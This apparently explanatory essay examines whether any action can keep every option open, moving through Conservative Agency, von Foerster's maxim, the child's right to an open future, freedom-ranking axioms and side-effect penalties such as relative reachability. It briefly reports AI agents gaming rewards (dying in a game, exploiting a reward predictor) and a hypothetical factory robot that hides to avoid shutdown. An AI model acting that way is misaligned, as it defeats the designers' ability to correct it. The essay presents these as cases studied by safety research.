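# Why every action forecloses some option, and how to weigh which future options matter

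## Why an agent would keep options open

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. It keeps its options open when it avoids actions that would put later possibilities out of reach. People have long advised each other to do this, and over roughly the last decade AI safety researchers have tried to write the advice as a formula for machines. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, or suspects that it is working toward the wrong goal, has good reason to keep the means of changing course. But every action removes some possibility, and so does waiting. Defenders of the idea therefore usually end up arguing that certain options matter more than others, and they then have to explain which ones and by how much.

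### A factory robot with the wrong goal

One reason for a machine to keep options open is that its designers can make mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by trial and error, designers write a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns to get the highest total score it can. It is hard to write a reward function that covers everything the designers care about. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a program that died on purpose in a video game to avoid a level where points were harder to get at first, and another that volleyed a Pong ball indefinitely to exploit a flaw in a learned predictor of its reward.

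Mistakes like these do little harm, because anybody can restart a video game. Turner and colleagues worry about mistakes nobody can undo, and they give the example of a robotic assistant in a factory. If a mistake in its reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and the robot will go to the right place. But if the mistake leads the robot to break an expensive machine, fixing the reward won't repair the machine.

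They describe the process as a game in rounds. In each round, the designers supply or correct a reward, and the agent works out the best way to earn it and acts accordingly. The agent's performance is measured by the correct reward over all the rounds, including the early ones before anyone had written that reward down. Its *regret* is the shortfall from the best it could have done. Equipment that breaks in the first round can add to the regret in every later round.

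*Conservative Agency* argues that an agent can protect a goal nobody has given it because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, a broken vase interferes with every goal involving vases, and the expensive machine can make several kinds of widget. An agent that leaves the floor, vase and machine intact therefore preserves the means to many goals it isn't pursuing, and the correct one is probably among them. If the correct goal turns out to require scrapping the machine, the robot can still do that in round two, but it may be unable to repair a machine it has already scrapped.

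Turner and colleagues claim only that keeping options open for arbitrary goals often keeps them open for the right one. They treat this link as a hypothesis, which they tested in small simulated grids using a method they call attainable utility preservation.

### The same robot in numbers

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which a toy version of the factory with invented numbers can illustrate. The assistant stands at the workshop door with a crate that it has to put on a shelf at the far end. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In this example, it covers where the assistant and the crate are and whether the machine works. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The assistant can cut straight across the floor, which takes two steps and knocks the machine over; follow the wall, which takes four steps and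 touches nothing; or stand still. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Here, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The *reward* is 1 on the step that puts the crate on the shelf and 0 on every other step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. For example, the assistant always cuts across under one policy and always follows the wall under another.

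Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, cutting across earns its reward on the second step and is worth 0.9. Following the wall earns it on the fourth and is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. The *value function* gives, for each state, the most that an agent can expect to collect from there on if it follows the best policy. At the door that is 0.9. One can also ask for the value of a state once the first action is fixed, which researchers call a Q-value: standing still for one step and then cutting across is worth 0.81. (A γ of 0.9 makes for a very impatient robot. Turner and colleagues used 0.996 as their default, at which a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about two thirds.)

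So an agent that maximizes this reward breaks the machine for a gain of 0.171. It does so because the reward covers only the crate, not out of malice or miscalculation. Dario Amodei and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that a reward confined to one aspect of the world amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

Now suppose that, just after the crate arrives, the designers realize they needed production rather than the crate, and correct the reward to 1 for every step in which the assistant runs the machine, which stands beside the shelf. The value from then on is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if the machine works and 0 if it is broken. Discounted back four steps to the door, the 10 is worth about 6.6. On these figures, the walk along the wall has the higher expected value if the designers put the chance of such a correction above about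 2.5 percent.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result, and a cheap machine or a longer wall would change it. The calculation is also odd because it requires the alternative goal and its probability, and designers who could list both would do better to write them into the reward at the start. Option preservation is for cases where designers can't list them.

A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it from the present state. An *option* is any state, outcome or course of events that the agent could still bring about later. An action *forecloses* an option if it makes that option unavailable. In the toy factory, cutting across the floor knocks over the machine, which forecloses every option that involves a working machine. The *option set* of an action is the set of options that remain available after it. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing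 for one step. A *baseline* is the point of comparison for the options an action leaves, such as the starting state or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A *penalty* is the amount a designer subtracts from the reward for the options an action removes or changes. A penalty of 0.2 for knocking over the machine is enough to make the assistant go along the wall, and the designer doesn't have to know what the machine will be useful for.

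This doesn't settle whose options the agent should keep open. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing. It would earn no reward once switched off, so it has an incentive to hide. Hiding keeps many options open for the robot but takes away its designers' chance to correct it, which is the option the whole argument was about.

### Von Foerster's maxim

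As a general rule of conduct, the idea is much older than these formulas. Heinz von Foerster (1973) ended his lecture *On Constructing a Reality* with what he called the Ethical Imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster was a Viennese physicist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Most of the lecture is about perception and the nervous system, and he gives hardly any argument for the imperative. Shortly before stating it, he says that whoever alone decides how to act is responsible for the act, and that the most popular game of the day is to make somebody else responsible.

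He came closer to giving a reason in a 1990 address to family therapists in Paris, published as von Foerster (1991), *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*. He argued that for some questions, such as whether a given number is divisible by two, the framework in which people ask them already fixes the answer. He called others, such as how the universe began, undecidable in principle. Nothing compels people to answer those one way or the other, so they are free to choose their answers and responsible for them. Many find that burden unbearable and pass it on by claiming that they had no choice. The imperative follows a few paragraphs later. Von Foerster doesn't state the link, but it is presumably that a person with more choices has less use for that excuse.

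In the same address, von Foerster distinguished moral codes, which people lay down for others in the form "Thou shalt", from ethics, which has the form "I shall". The imperative of 1973 is an order to everybody, so by his own distinction it was in the wrong form, and this later made him unhappy with the wording. Dodig-Crnkovic, in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, quotes an interview with Bernhard Poerksen in which von Foerster admits that he hadn't chosen his words very carefully and wishes he had addressed the sentence to himself, as "Heinz". The online edition of von Foerster (1995), *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc*, likewise marks a version beginning with "I" as the preferred one.

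The pronoun matters for anyone who wants to build the maxim into a machine. A person who adopts a rule for himself can decide as he goes along what counts as a choice worth having, but a designer has to decide beforehand, for an agent that will apply the rule as written.

Von Foerster seems to have had such a judgment in mind. In *Invitation to Recursioning*, Pangaro recalls from a 1998 conversation that von Foerster disliked the word "options" in restatements of the maxim because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. According to Pangaro, he meant viable alternatives, each of them a way to act effectively given one's goals. This is one colleague's recollection, and the published maxim has only the word "number". But if Pangaro is right, von Foerster meant the maxim to take goals into account from the start, not just to count alternatives.

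Sweeting, in *Undeciding the Decidable*, thinks the maxim is of limited help where there is conflict, inequality or a need for collective action. One person's extra choices may reduce another's. He proposes increasing the number of decisions people get to make, rather than the number of possibilities they choose between. A professional working under a code of practice is responsible for following it, but someone else has already settled what is in it. If the same professional joins the team that writes the code, they have to decide whose interests it covers and which values come first. Reopening the code adds these decisions, even if it gives practitioners no more options on a given day.

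In 2020, Hannes Hornischer, Simon Plakolb, Georg Jäger and Manfred Füllsack proposed in the journal *Constructivist Foundations* that Future State Maximization is the computational form of von Foerster's ethical imperative. Roughly, the agent looks ahead from each action it could take and picks the one that leaves it the most future states. The proposal drew several commentaries. In *Control and Behavior*, Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii (2020) argue that the two ideas overlap, but that neither is an interpretation of the other. *The Relationship of Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* (2020) objects to using the name as an umbrella term and draws on research on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later observe. In *Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks*, Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues (2020) replied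 that the commentaries had shown a need to clarify some definitions, and revisited the core terms and how they fit with von Foerster's ideas.

Dodig-Crnkovic argues that a procedure that maximizes future states has no criteria for which of the many choices are good. For von Foerster, those criteria came from what he called dialogics, the conversation in which people work out shared values, and she thinks something similar must guide the maximizing. She adds that complete freedom to explore a model's states does not guarantee an adequate solution to the problem the model represents. She was writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, when computational models helped people see what might happen, but people still had to discuss what the alternative futures were worth.

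A designer in the position of Turner and colleagues could reply that the reason for keeping the options was that the designer lacks criteria for good choices. That seems right, but it only works if the agent can keep all of its options. The assistant that follows the wall saves the machine but takes two extra steps, and it loses whatever else it could have done in those steps. Turner and colleagues give more everyday examples: reading their paper takes time that could have gone to learning woodworking, and a person out on a hike can't reach the airport as quickly. If the agent has to lose some options whatever it does, which ones may it lose?

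## The argument that no action preserves every option

The objection to keeping options open starts from the near-truism that every choice restricts later ones. *All choices restrict future choices* (Fitz-Claridge, 1995) gives everyday examples. Once Fitz-Claridge decides to buy a certain computer, she has less choice of software and less money for everything else. If she spends the summer in America, she can't go to the Henley Regatta. She was answering Anthony O'Hear, who had argued that too much choice during a child's education may narrow the child's choices later. She replied that every choice does that, and that most people accept it in other parts of life without complaint.

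In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To act is to bring about one of several possible continuations.
2. Once the agent has acted, it can no longer bring about the others.
3. To preserve every option is to lose none of them.
4. So no action preserves every option. Waiting doesn't either, because an agent that waits has also picked one continuation out of several.

Premise 3 only states what "every" means. Premise 1 needs the word "several", since someone with only one available action loses nothing by taking it, but few real situations offer only one. That leaves premise 2, whose truth depends on what an option is. An option could be a whole course of events from now to the end, or just a state of the world that the agent could still reach.

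### Options as whole histories

A *history* is a complete course of events. If an agent has 3 possible actions at each of 5 steps, and every sequence of actions produces a different history, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible histories. The first action leaves only the 3⁴, or 81, histories that begin with it. The other 162 are permanently ruled out, because the agent can't go back and change its first action. The second action leaves 27 histories, and the third leaves 9. In general, with b possible actions at each step and n steps to go, one action reduces the number of possible histories from bⁿ to bⁿ⁻¹.

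Premise 2 therefore always holds for histories, even if the agent can undo its action. An agent that steps left and then right is back where it began, but its history is different from the one in which it stood still twice. The premise also holds if the agent has unlimited time. There would be infinitely many possible histories both before and after the action, so the count would no longer fall, but every history that starts with a different action would still be out of reach.

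This version of the argument is of limited use because it applies equally to all actions. In the example, every first action leaves 81 histories, whether the agent stands still or knocks over an expensive machine. Also, nobody would miss most of the lost histories. A summer in America rules out every history in which Fitz-Claridge is at Henley that year, but if she wants to see the regatta, going next year will probably do.

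### Options as states

Premise 2 is false for an agent with unlimited time in a corridor where it can step left, step right or wait, and can reverse every step. Wherever it goes, it can still reach every cell, so none of its actions forecloses a state.

At least when the results of actions are certain, an action preserves every reachable state if and only if some sequence of actions leads back to the state the agent has just left. If the agent can return, it can then go anywhere it could have gone before. Otherwise, it has lost at least the state it was in.

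With unlimited time, the factory assistant that follows the wall passes this test because it can carry the crate back. The assistant that cuts across the floor fails because it can't return to a state in which the machine works. So when options are states, not every action forecloses one, although the action the designers were worried about does. Waiting can also fail the test if the world changes by itself, as when a roof falls in because nobody repaired it.

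Whether a state can recur depends on what its description includes. If the description includes the date, no state recurs, and every action forecloses the present one. Including everything anyone remembers has nearly the same effect. States then behave like histories, and premise 2 is true again, but only because of how the states are described.

A deadline also makes the premise true again, and this is probably the more important case, since people and machines rarely have unlimited time. If the corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, an agent in cell 3 with two steps remaining can reach all of them. If it moves left to cell 2, it has one step remaining and can reach only cells 1, 2 and 3. If it moves right, it can reach only 3, 4 and 5. If it waits for one step, it can reach 2, 3 and 4, but neither end of the corridor. Every action therefore puts two cells out of reach.

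With a little more time, the result is different:

| Steps left in cell 3 | Cells still reachable after a step to either side | Cells still reachable after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

With four steps left, the agent can move either way and still reach any of the five cells. With three left, it can keep all five within reach only by waiting. With two left, every action puts at least one cell out of reach. So premise 2 becomes true when the agent has no time to spare, but a deadline alone doesn't make it true.

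Most everyday examples of foreclosed options are of this kind. Fitz-Claridge mentions a child who studies medicine instead of spending hours every day at the piano, and who might then find it hard to become a concert pianist. No single afternoon of anatomy rules out that career, but enough of them probably do. A discount factor works like a soft deadline. Even with unlimited time, a step left in the corridor makes the right-hand end worth less, though it remains reachable.

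### An ideal nobody can fully meet

If the agent is short of time and every action forecloses some option, then a rule against foreclosing any option forbids every action, including waiting. This is an objection to the rule, but not yet to valuing open options.

An ideal that nobody can fully meet can still be used to rank actions, provided that someone can tell which action falls further short of it. A surgeon at a train crash may be unable to save everyone, but it still makes sense to value survival, and she does better to save nine people out of ten than to save six. The comparison is easy here, at least if each life counts the same. The four-step argument doesn't address whether we can also tell which actions fall further short of preserving every option.

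If action A leaves open every option that action B does, and at least one more, then A has the better option set. In mathematical terms, A's set *includes* B's. This comparison assumes that an extra option does no harm, but it doesn't require deciding how much any option matters.

Inclusion does settle some cases. In the corridor with three steps remaining, waiting keeps all five cells reachable, while a step to the left keeps only four of them, so waiting preserves more options. In the factory with unlimited time, the assistant that follows the wall can still knock the machine over afterwards, so it can reach every state that the other route leaves reachable, and more.

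But inclusion fails in exactly the cases where the objection applies. With two steps left in the corridor, the three option sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, and none of them includes another. The 81 histories that begin with one action don't even overlap with the 81 that begin with another. If inclusion were the only way to compare losses, the objector would be right that "keep your options open" is no help to an agent when every action removes some option. Defenders need a *weight*, a number for how much the loss of one option counts against the loss of another.

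### A plot of land

Suppose a woman has inherited a plot of land with an old barn on it. She can do one thing with the plot this year, and next year she will settle on a use for it. She now has five options for that use: grow wheat, grow barley, grow oats, turn the barn into a museum, or let the land become a wetland. The example ignores any finer distinctions.

If she ploughs, she first has to drain the wet half of the land, which destroys the wetland. She then has no money left to repair the barn, which falls down over the winter. If she repairs the barn, the builders lay a gravel yard over the dry half, where the cereals would have grown. If she waits, the barn still falls down, and a brewer's offer for her barley and a mill's offer for her oats expire, though the offer for her wheat stands.

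| Action | Uses still open next year | Uses foreclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Plough the land | wheat, barley, oats | museum, wetland |
| Repair the barn | museum, wetland | wheat, barley, oats |
| Wait | wetland, wheat | barley, oats, museum |

None of these option sets includes another. Ploughing and repairing leave no use in common. Waiting shares wheat with ploughing and the wetland with repairing, but each of those actions also keeps something that waiting loses. So inclusion gives the owner no reason to prefer any of the three. Inclusion can still rank some actions. If a neighbour offered to pay her to tip rubble on the dry half, only the wetland would be left, while repairing and waiting both keep the wetland and something else, though she would hardly need a theory to see this.

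Waiting also forecloses options. If she spends the year making up her mind, she loses the museum, the barley and the oats without deciding against any of them.

The result also depends on how she lists the uses. Had she written "cereals" as a single use, ploughing would leave {cereals} and waiting would leave {cereals, wetland}. Waiting would then keep every use that ploughing keeps and one more, so it would come out ahead, even though the land is the same. That list is better only if she doesn't mind which cereal she grows. She could instead count the uses, which would favour ploughing on the original list, but she would then need a reason to treat losing oats as equal to losing the museum.

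### The child's right to an open future

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem for more than forty years. In 1980, Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, proposed that every child has a right to an open future. Millum explains his reasoning in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults have some rights that only people able to make their own decisions can exercise, such as the right to practise a religion. A small child can't exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance. In Feinberg's example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would already violate its right to walk down the public sidewalk. He called these *rights-in-trust*, because others have to save them for the child until it grows up, and he called them collectively the right to an open future.

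Feinberg is less clear about how open a child's future has to be. He once wrote that children should reach maturity "with as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", but elsewhere he objected only to conduct that closes "certain key options". *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, one of many later works that apply his idea to medicine, describes him as deliberately vague about its scope.

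One of Feinberg's examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 U.S. Supreme Court case about Amish schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers stopped sending theirs after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on the ground of religious freedom. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that a state may try to give them "an option other than the life they have led in the past". He voted for the parents partly because Wisconsin hadn't shown that children who left after the eighth grade would be unable to pick up academic skills later. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, thought that a child who left then would be "forever barred" from the modern world's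 diversity, and he wanted the courts to ask the children themselves.

Part of this disagreement is over a factual question, whether leaving school after the eighth grade can be reversed. Douglas was sure that it couldn't, and White wasn't persuaded. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, asks how many of those who leave then ever resume their studies in the eleventh grade.

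Going to school can also close off options. In Teaching American History's edited text of *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Chief Justice Warren Burger explains for the majority that Amish children have to learn manual work and grow into the faith during adolescence, before they take on the obligations of adult baptism, and that high school would take them away from the community in those years. If Burger was right, the children had too little time left to keep both paths open, so Wisconsin's proposal and the parents' would each have closed off an option.

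Feinberg wrote that an education which fits a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options", yet he accepted the Court's decision. According to Bandman, Feinberg's reason was that two years of school make a minor difference to the child but may be crucial to the survival of the Amish sect. Bandman calls this inconsistent, and it is if the child's right covers every option. If Feinberg was comparing losses, he could accept a small one to avoid a large one, but the large loss here falls on the sect, and it is odd to weigh that against a right that belongs to the child.

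### Whether any upbringing leaves everything open

Other critics doubt that parents can keep a child's future open. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes the political theorist William Galston, who objects that families can't help shaping children in specific ways. She adds that Claudia Mills, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), similarly questions whether an open future is possible or even desirable.

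Feinberg anticipated some of this. A person needs a self in order to determine her own life, and her parents have already helped form that self. He answered that a child is never wholly unformed and contributes more to her own character at each stage, so she can become largely self-determining without having started from nothing. He also expected parents to pass on their values, so Murdoch thinks Galston has misread him. On Murdoch's reading, Feinberg has no problem with family influence as long as the child, once grown, is free to choose her own idea of a good life.

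This reply seems fair when applied to values. A parent who praises farming every evening makes the child less likely to become an oceanographer, but the child can still become one. The reply doesn't address time and skill, though. Some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood, and a child has limited hours to learn them. Time spent on violin leaves less for chess or a second language, and parents who leave those hours empty may close off all three.

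Mianna Lotz answered Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). As Millum quotes her, she holds that parents have to help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options", along with the skills to find information and reflect critically. Parents can do this, so the objection that every upbringing closes some paths no longer counts against the right. But Lotz's version requires someone to decide which options are valuable. Millum also points out that Lotz doesn't use Feinberg's derivation to work out what parents owe, and instead draws on other philosophers' arguments about helping people to become autonomous.

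That judgment is still needed even if modern society offers young adults many more options than a traditionalist religious community does, as *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) grants. Some options available among the Amish are not available outside, so a child who leaves loses some options while gaining many others, as with the plot of land. The article concludes that a state which aims to give every child the greatest possible set of options can't claim to be neutral between ways of life, because it has to hold that an autonomous life is better. It argues that the state should largely stay out of the matter instead.

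How much is lost again depends on whether an option is a history or a state. Two years in a public high school certainly rule out a life spent entirely inside an Amish community, which is a history. Being an Amish farmer at 30 is a state, and whether a high-school graduate can still reach it depends on how hard it is to learn the work and join the church later. The article's point therefore holds for histories, but supporting it for states requires evidence about people who have tried to become Amish farmers after high school.

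The same ambiguity lets both sides of a debate use the same slogan. *Beyond an Open Future* (2017) discusses whether parents may use technology to improve their children's mental abilities. It reports that supporters and opponents both claim to promote an open future.

### From every option to a reasonable range

Millum thinks the child's right to an open future fails on any reading that would make it useful. On a strong reading, it protects every option the future adult would be free to choose, as far as feasible. On a moderate reading, it protects only a reasonable range of those options. On a weak reading, it protects only the child's development into someone able to choose, not any options, and hardly anyone disputes that children have this right.

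He argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading. The method is to take each freedom adults have, list the actions it protects, and protect in advance whatever a child will need to perform them. No step removes any option from the list. Adults are free to publish newspapers and broadcast their opinions on television, so parents or the state would have to give every child the means to do both by adulthood, which would ruin them financially.

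Millum has two cases against a possible reply, that parents only have to avoid closing options and don't have to supply any. In one, a popular sect admits only people whom it baptized as infants. Its leader offers to baptize Graeme's baby daughter at home, free of charge, and Graeme refuses. In the other, Shamina takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed options that their children would have been free to take up as adults, but it is hard to believe that either has violated a right. Graeme's case is especially awkward for anyone who thinks that doing nothing is safe, because he only declined an offer.

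Millum also criticizes the arguments for the right. He says the example of the baby on the sidewalk is misleading, because cutting off its legs would violate its right to bodily integrity even if nobody expected it ever to walk. The baby would also lose the capacity to walk, which is different from losing access to particular walks. Another argument holds that because a child will one day have a right to make certain choices, nobody may make them for her now. Millum answers that respect for autonomy concerns what an autonomous person decides at the time. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A child isn't autonomous yet, so anyone making this argument has to explain why her later autonomy restricts what others may do now, which is the point in dispute.

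Millum finds the moderate reading much more plausible, and most philosophers who cite Feinberg adopt it. One argument for it is that a right to own property has little point for someone who will never have any, so people who value the right should also want everyone to have some real opportunity to use it. But this argument starts from the value of the opportunities, so applying it requires already knowing which ones matter. Feinberg's account was attractive because it seemed to let people work that out from rights they already agreed about. *No right to an open future* (Millum 2025) goes further and argues that any justified claim made in the name of a right to an open future rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Millum thinks that talk of an open future only hides the considerations that matter.

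Someone who retreats from "all options" to "a reasonable range" can therefore no longer object to an action just because it forecloses an option, since some losses are now acceptable. They have to show that the option belonged in the range or that too few others are left, and the idea of openness can't provide a standard for either. Graeme and Shamina escape blame only because most people already think a child can do without membership of one sect and lessons in one more language.

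Open options still have value after this retreat. Millum may well be right that a child's interests explain everything worth saying about her future, but her parents don't know at her birth whether those interests will involve music or medicine. As with the machine in the factory, keeping several paths open is a sensible way to serve interests that nobody can yet list. On this view, openness is a means to serving those interests, and how much of it is worth having depends on what the options might be good for.

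The owner of the plot can't choose between ploughing and repairing the barn by asking which leaves "a reasonable range" of uses. Ploughing leaves her three, all of them cereals, while repairing the barn leaves two very different ones. She could call either range reasonable, so to choose she has to decide how much each loss matters.

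## Counting every option equally

The simplest weighting gives every option the same weight, so the agent compares two option sets by counting the options in each. The owner of the plot would therefore plough, because ploughing leaves her three possible uses and not ploughing leaves two. Counting still requires a judgment about what matters, since she has to justify both the equal weights and her list of uses.

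### Three axioms that lead to counting

There is a well-known argument that she has to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. They placed three conditions, or axioms, on the ranking:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice (*indifference between no-choice situations*).
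2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone (*strict monotonicity*).
3. If an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both doesn't change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing it again (*independence*).

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that only one ranking meets all these conditions, the one in which A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if A contains at least as many options as B.

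The plot of land shows how the proof works. Indifference makes {wheat} tie with {museum}. By independence, adding barley to both makes {wheat, barley} tie with {museum, barley}. Indifference also makes {barley} tie with {wetland}, and adding the museum to both makes {museum, barley} tie with {museum, wetland}. By transitivity, {wheat, barley} then ties with {museum, wetland}, the options left after repairing the barn. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two sets of the same size tie.

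By strict monotonicity, {barley, oats} ranks above {barley}. Adding wheat to both sets preserves the ranking, so {wheat, barley, oats} ranks above {wheat, barley}, which we already know ties with {museum, wetland}. Ploughing therefore ranks above repairing. The same argument works for any two sets of different sizes. A subset of the larger set with as many options as the smaller set ties with the smaller set, and adding back each remaining option makes that subset strictly better.

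Inclusion couldn't rank any of the owner's three actions against another, but these axioms rank every pair of sets. As Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) note in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, the comparability of every pair follows from the axioms and doesn't have to be assumed.

### Why the result looks like an impossibility

Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend counting, which their own summary calls a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. Three conditions that each look plausible lead to a rule that nobody should accept, so at least one condition must be rejected. They suspected independence, because it ignores how similar the added option is to the existing ones.

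The economist Amartya Sen instead blamed the indifference axiom. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to go home from the office. In one case he is only allowed to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is only allowed to walk. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases because each has a single option, which Sen called absurd for someone who would rather walk. One can object to strict monotonicity in the same way, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of a person who can already walk.

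Jones and Sugden showed that one natural way of counting only the options that matter conflicts with indifference. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. In this version, adding a significant option always increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one never changes it. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, {walk, hop} beats {hop} because walking is significant, and ties with {walk} because hopping isn't. But indifference makes {walk} tie with {hop}, so {walk, hop} would have to both beat {hop} and tie with it.

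Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one produces the result. He first replaced strict monotonicity with the milder condition that a second option never reduces freedom. This allows only one more ranking, in which all sets tie. He then dropped the half of independence that concerns removing options, which allows rankings that count options only up to some limit. With a limit of two, the owner's three actions tie. So as long as the indifference axiom is kept, no ranking can favour two excellent options over three poor ones, and Foster concluded that this axiom is the main source of the result.

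He reads the theorem as an answer to how to measure freedom when one knows almost nothing about the options. If we know only that the options are different, we can do little but count them. This reading of the mathematics seems right to me, but it makes the theorem a poor guide for an owner who knows that adding a museum to the options is different from adding a third cereal.

Foster also rewrites the theorem to show where weights would go, representing each set as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each option it contains. Counting the options then means adding up the row. Without the indifference axiom, one would expect a sum in which each option has its own weight, and Foster asks whether the remaining axioms guarantee this. Barberà and colleagues report that Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derived such weights from other assumptions. One of these assumptions is that merely moving options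 between people can't give everyone more freedom. The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but the owner can't use it to find the museum's weight.

### A penalty with a place for weights

AI researchers came to equal weights from a more practical direction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to do its task without needless damage, and without a designer having to list every kind of damage. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times a penalty, where β is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. A large family of penalties has the form

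penalty = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current state))

Here x is a *source of value*, which can be almost anything an agent might want to achieve. Vₓ of a state measures how well the agent could achieve x from that state, and wₓ is the weight of x. The function f determines how to treat the difference, for example whether to count only losses or gains as well.

*Relative reachability* is the member of this family that gives every state an equal weight. Each state x is its own source of value, and Vₓ is the reachability of x, written R(s; x) for an agent in state s. With a discount factor, R is 1 if the agent is already in x and shrinks with each step it needs to get there. Without discounting, R is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach x. The weight wₓ is 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, and f(d) = max(d, 0), which keeps decreases and turns increases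 into zero. The result is

relative reachability penalty = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current state; x), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. If we treat the owner's five uses as the states and the present, when all five are still open, as the baseline, ploughing has a penalty of 2/5 and the other two actions each have a penalty of 3/5. The order is the same as in the simple count.

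Counting only decreases makes a difference when an action opens options as well as closing them. Suppose an action makes two states unreachable and two new ones reachable. The total number of reachable states is unchanged, but the relative reachability penalty is 2/|S|, because the new states don't offset the lost ones.

### The box in the corner

An older and simpler penalty, *unreachability*, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It depends only on whether, and how easily, the agent could return to that state. If the agent can't return at all, the penalty is 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred.

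Krakovna and colleagues tested the two penalties on a small grid called the Box environment, where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state exactly. Both pushes are therefore irreversible and have an unreachability of 1. Since the penalty is the same, it gives the agent no reason to take the longer path.

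Relative reachability distinguishes the two pushes. After the push to the right, the agent can still reach many arrangements in which the box is out of the corner. After the push down, it can reach none of them, so the average loss of reachability is larger.

In the experiment, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. It learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs and scaled them so that the longer path scores 1 and the corner scores 0. The agent scored close to 1 with relative reachability and 0 with unreachability for each of the three baselines they tried. It also scored 0 with no penalty.

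They chose β separately for each penalty, trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best. Unreachability failed even at its best setting, which suggests that the problem is what the penalty measures, not how strongly it is applied. The tuning also makes the success of relative reachability a bit less impressive, because the score reflects what the designers really wanted, and a designer who could compute that score for a real machine would hardly need a penalty.

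Relative reachability is still an odd measure of damage. If we ignore everything else, a room with three vases that nobody can mend has eight states, because each vase is either intact or broken. All eight are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Breaking two leaves two reachable (0.75), and breaking all three leaves one (0.875). The first vase therefore adds four times as much to the penalty as the third. With a hundred vases, the first still adds 0.5, and the other ninety-nine together add slightly less than that. Because the measure weights every state equally, how much a vase counts depends heavily on when the agent breaks it.

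Near the end of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that people often value being able to reach some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced another way of counting options, called *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open now and haven't worked out how it would change their lives. Owning one makes them better prepared. Empowerment is meant as a general measure of such preparedness that doesn't depend on a particular goal.

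Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. If A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent observes afterwards and s is the state it starts from, then

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute probability among its actions. I is the *mutual information*, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has an empowerment of 0.

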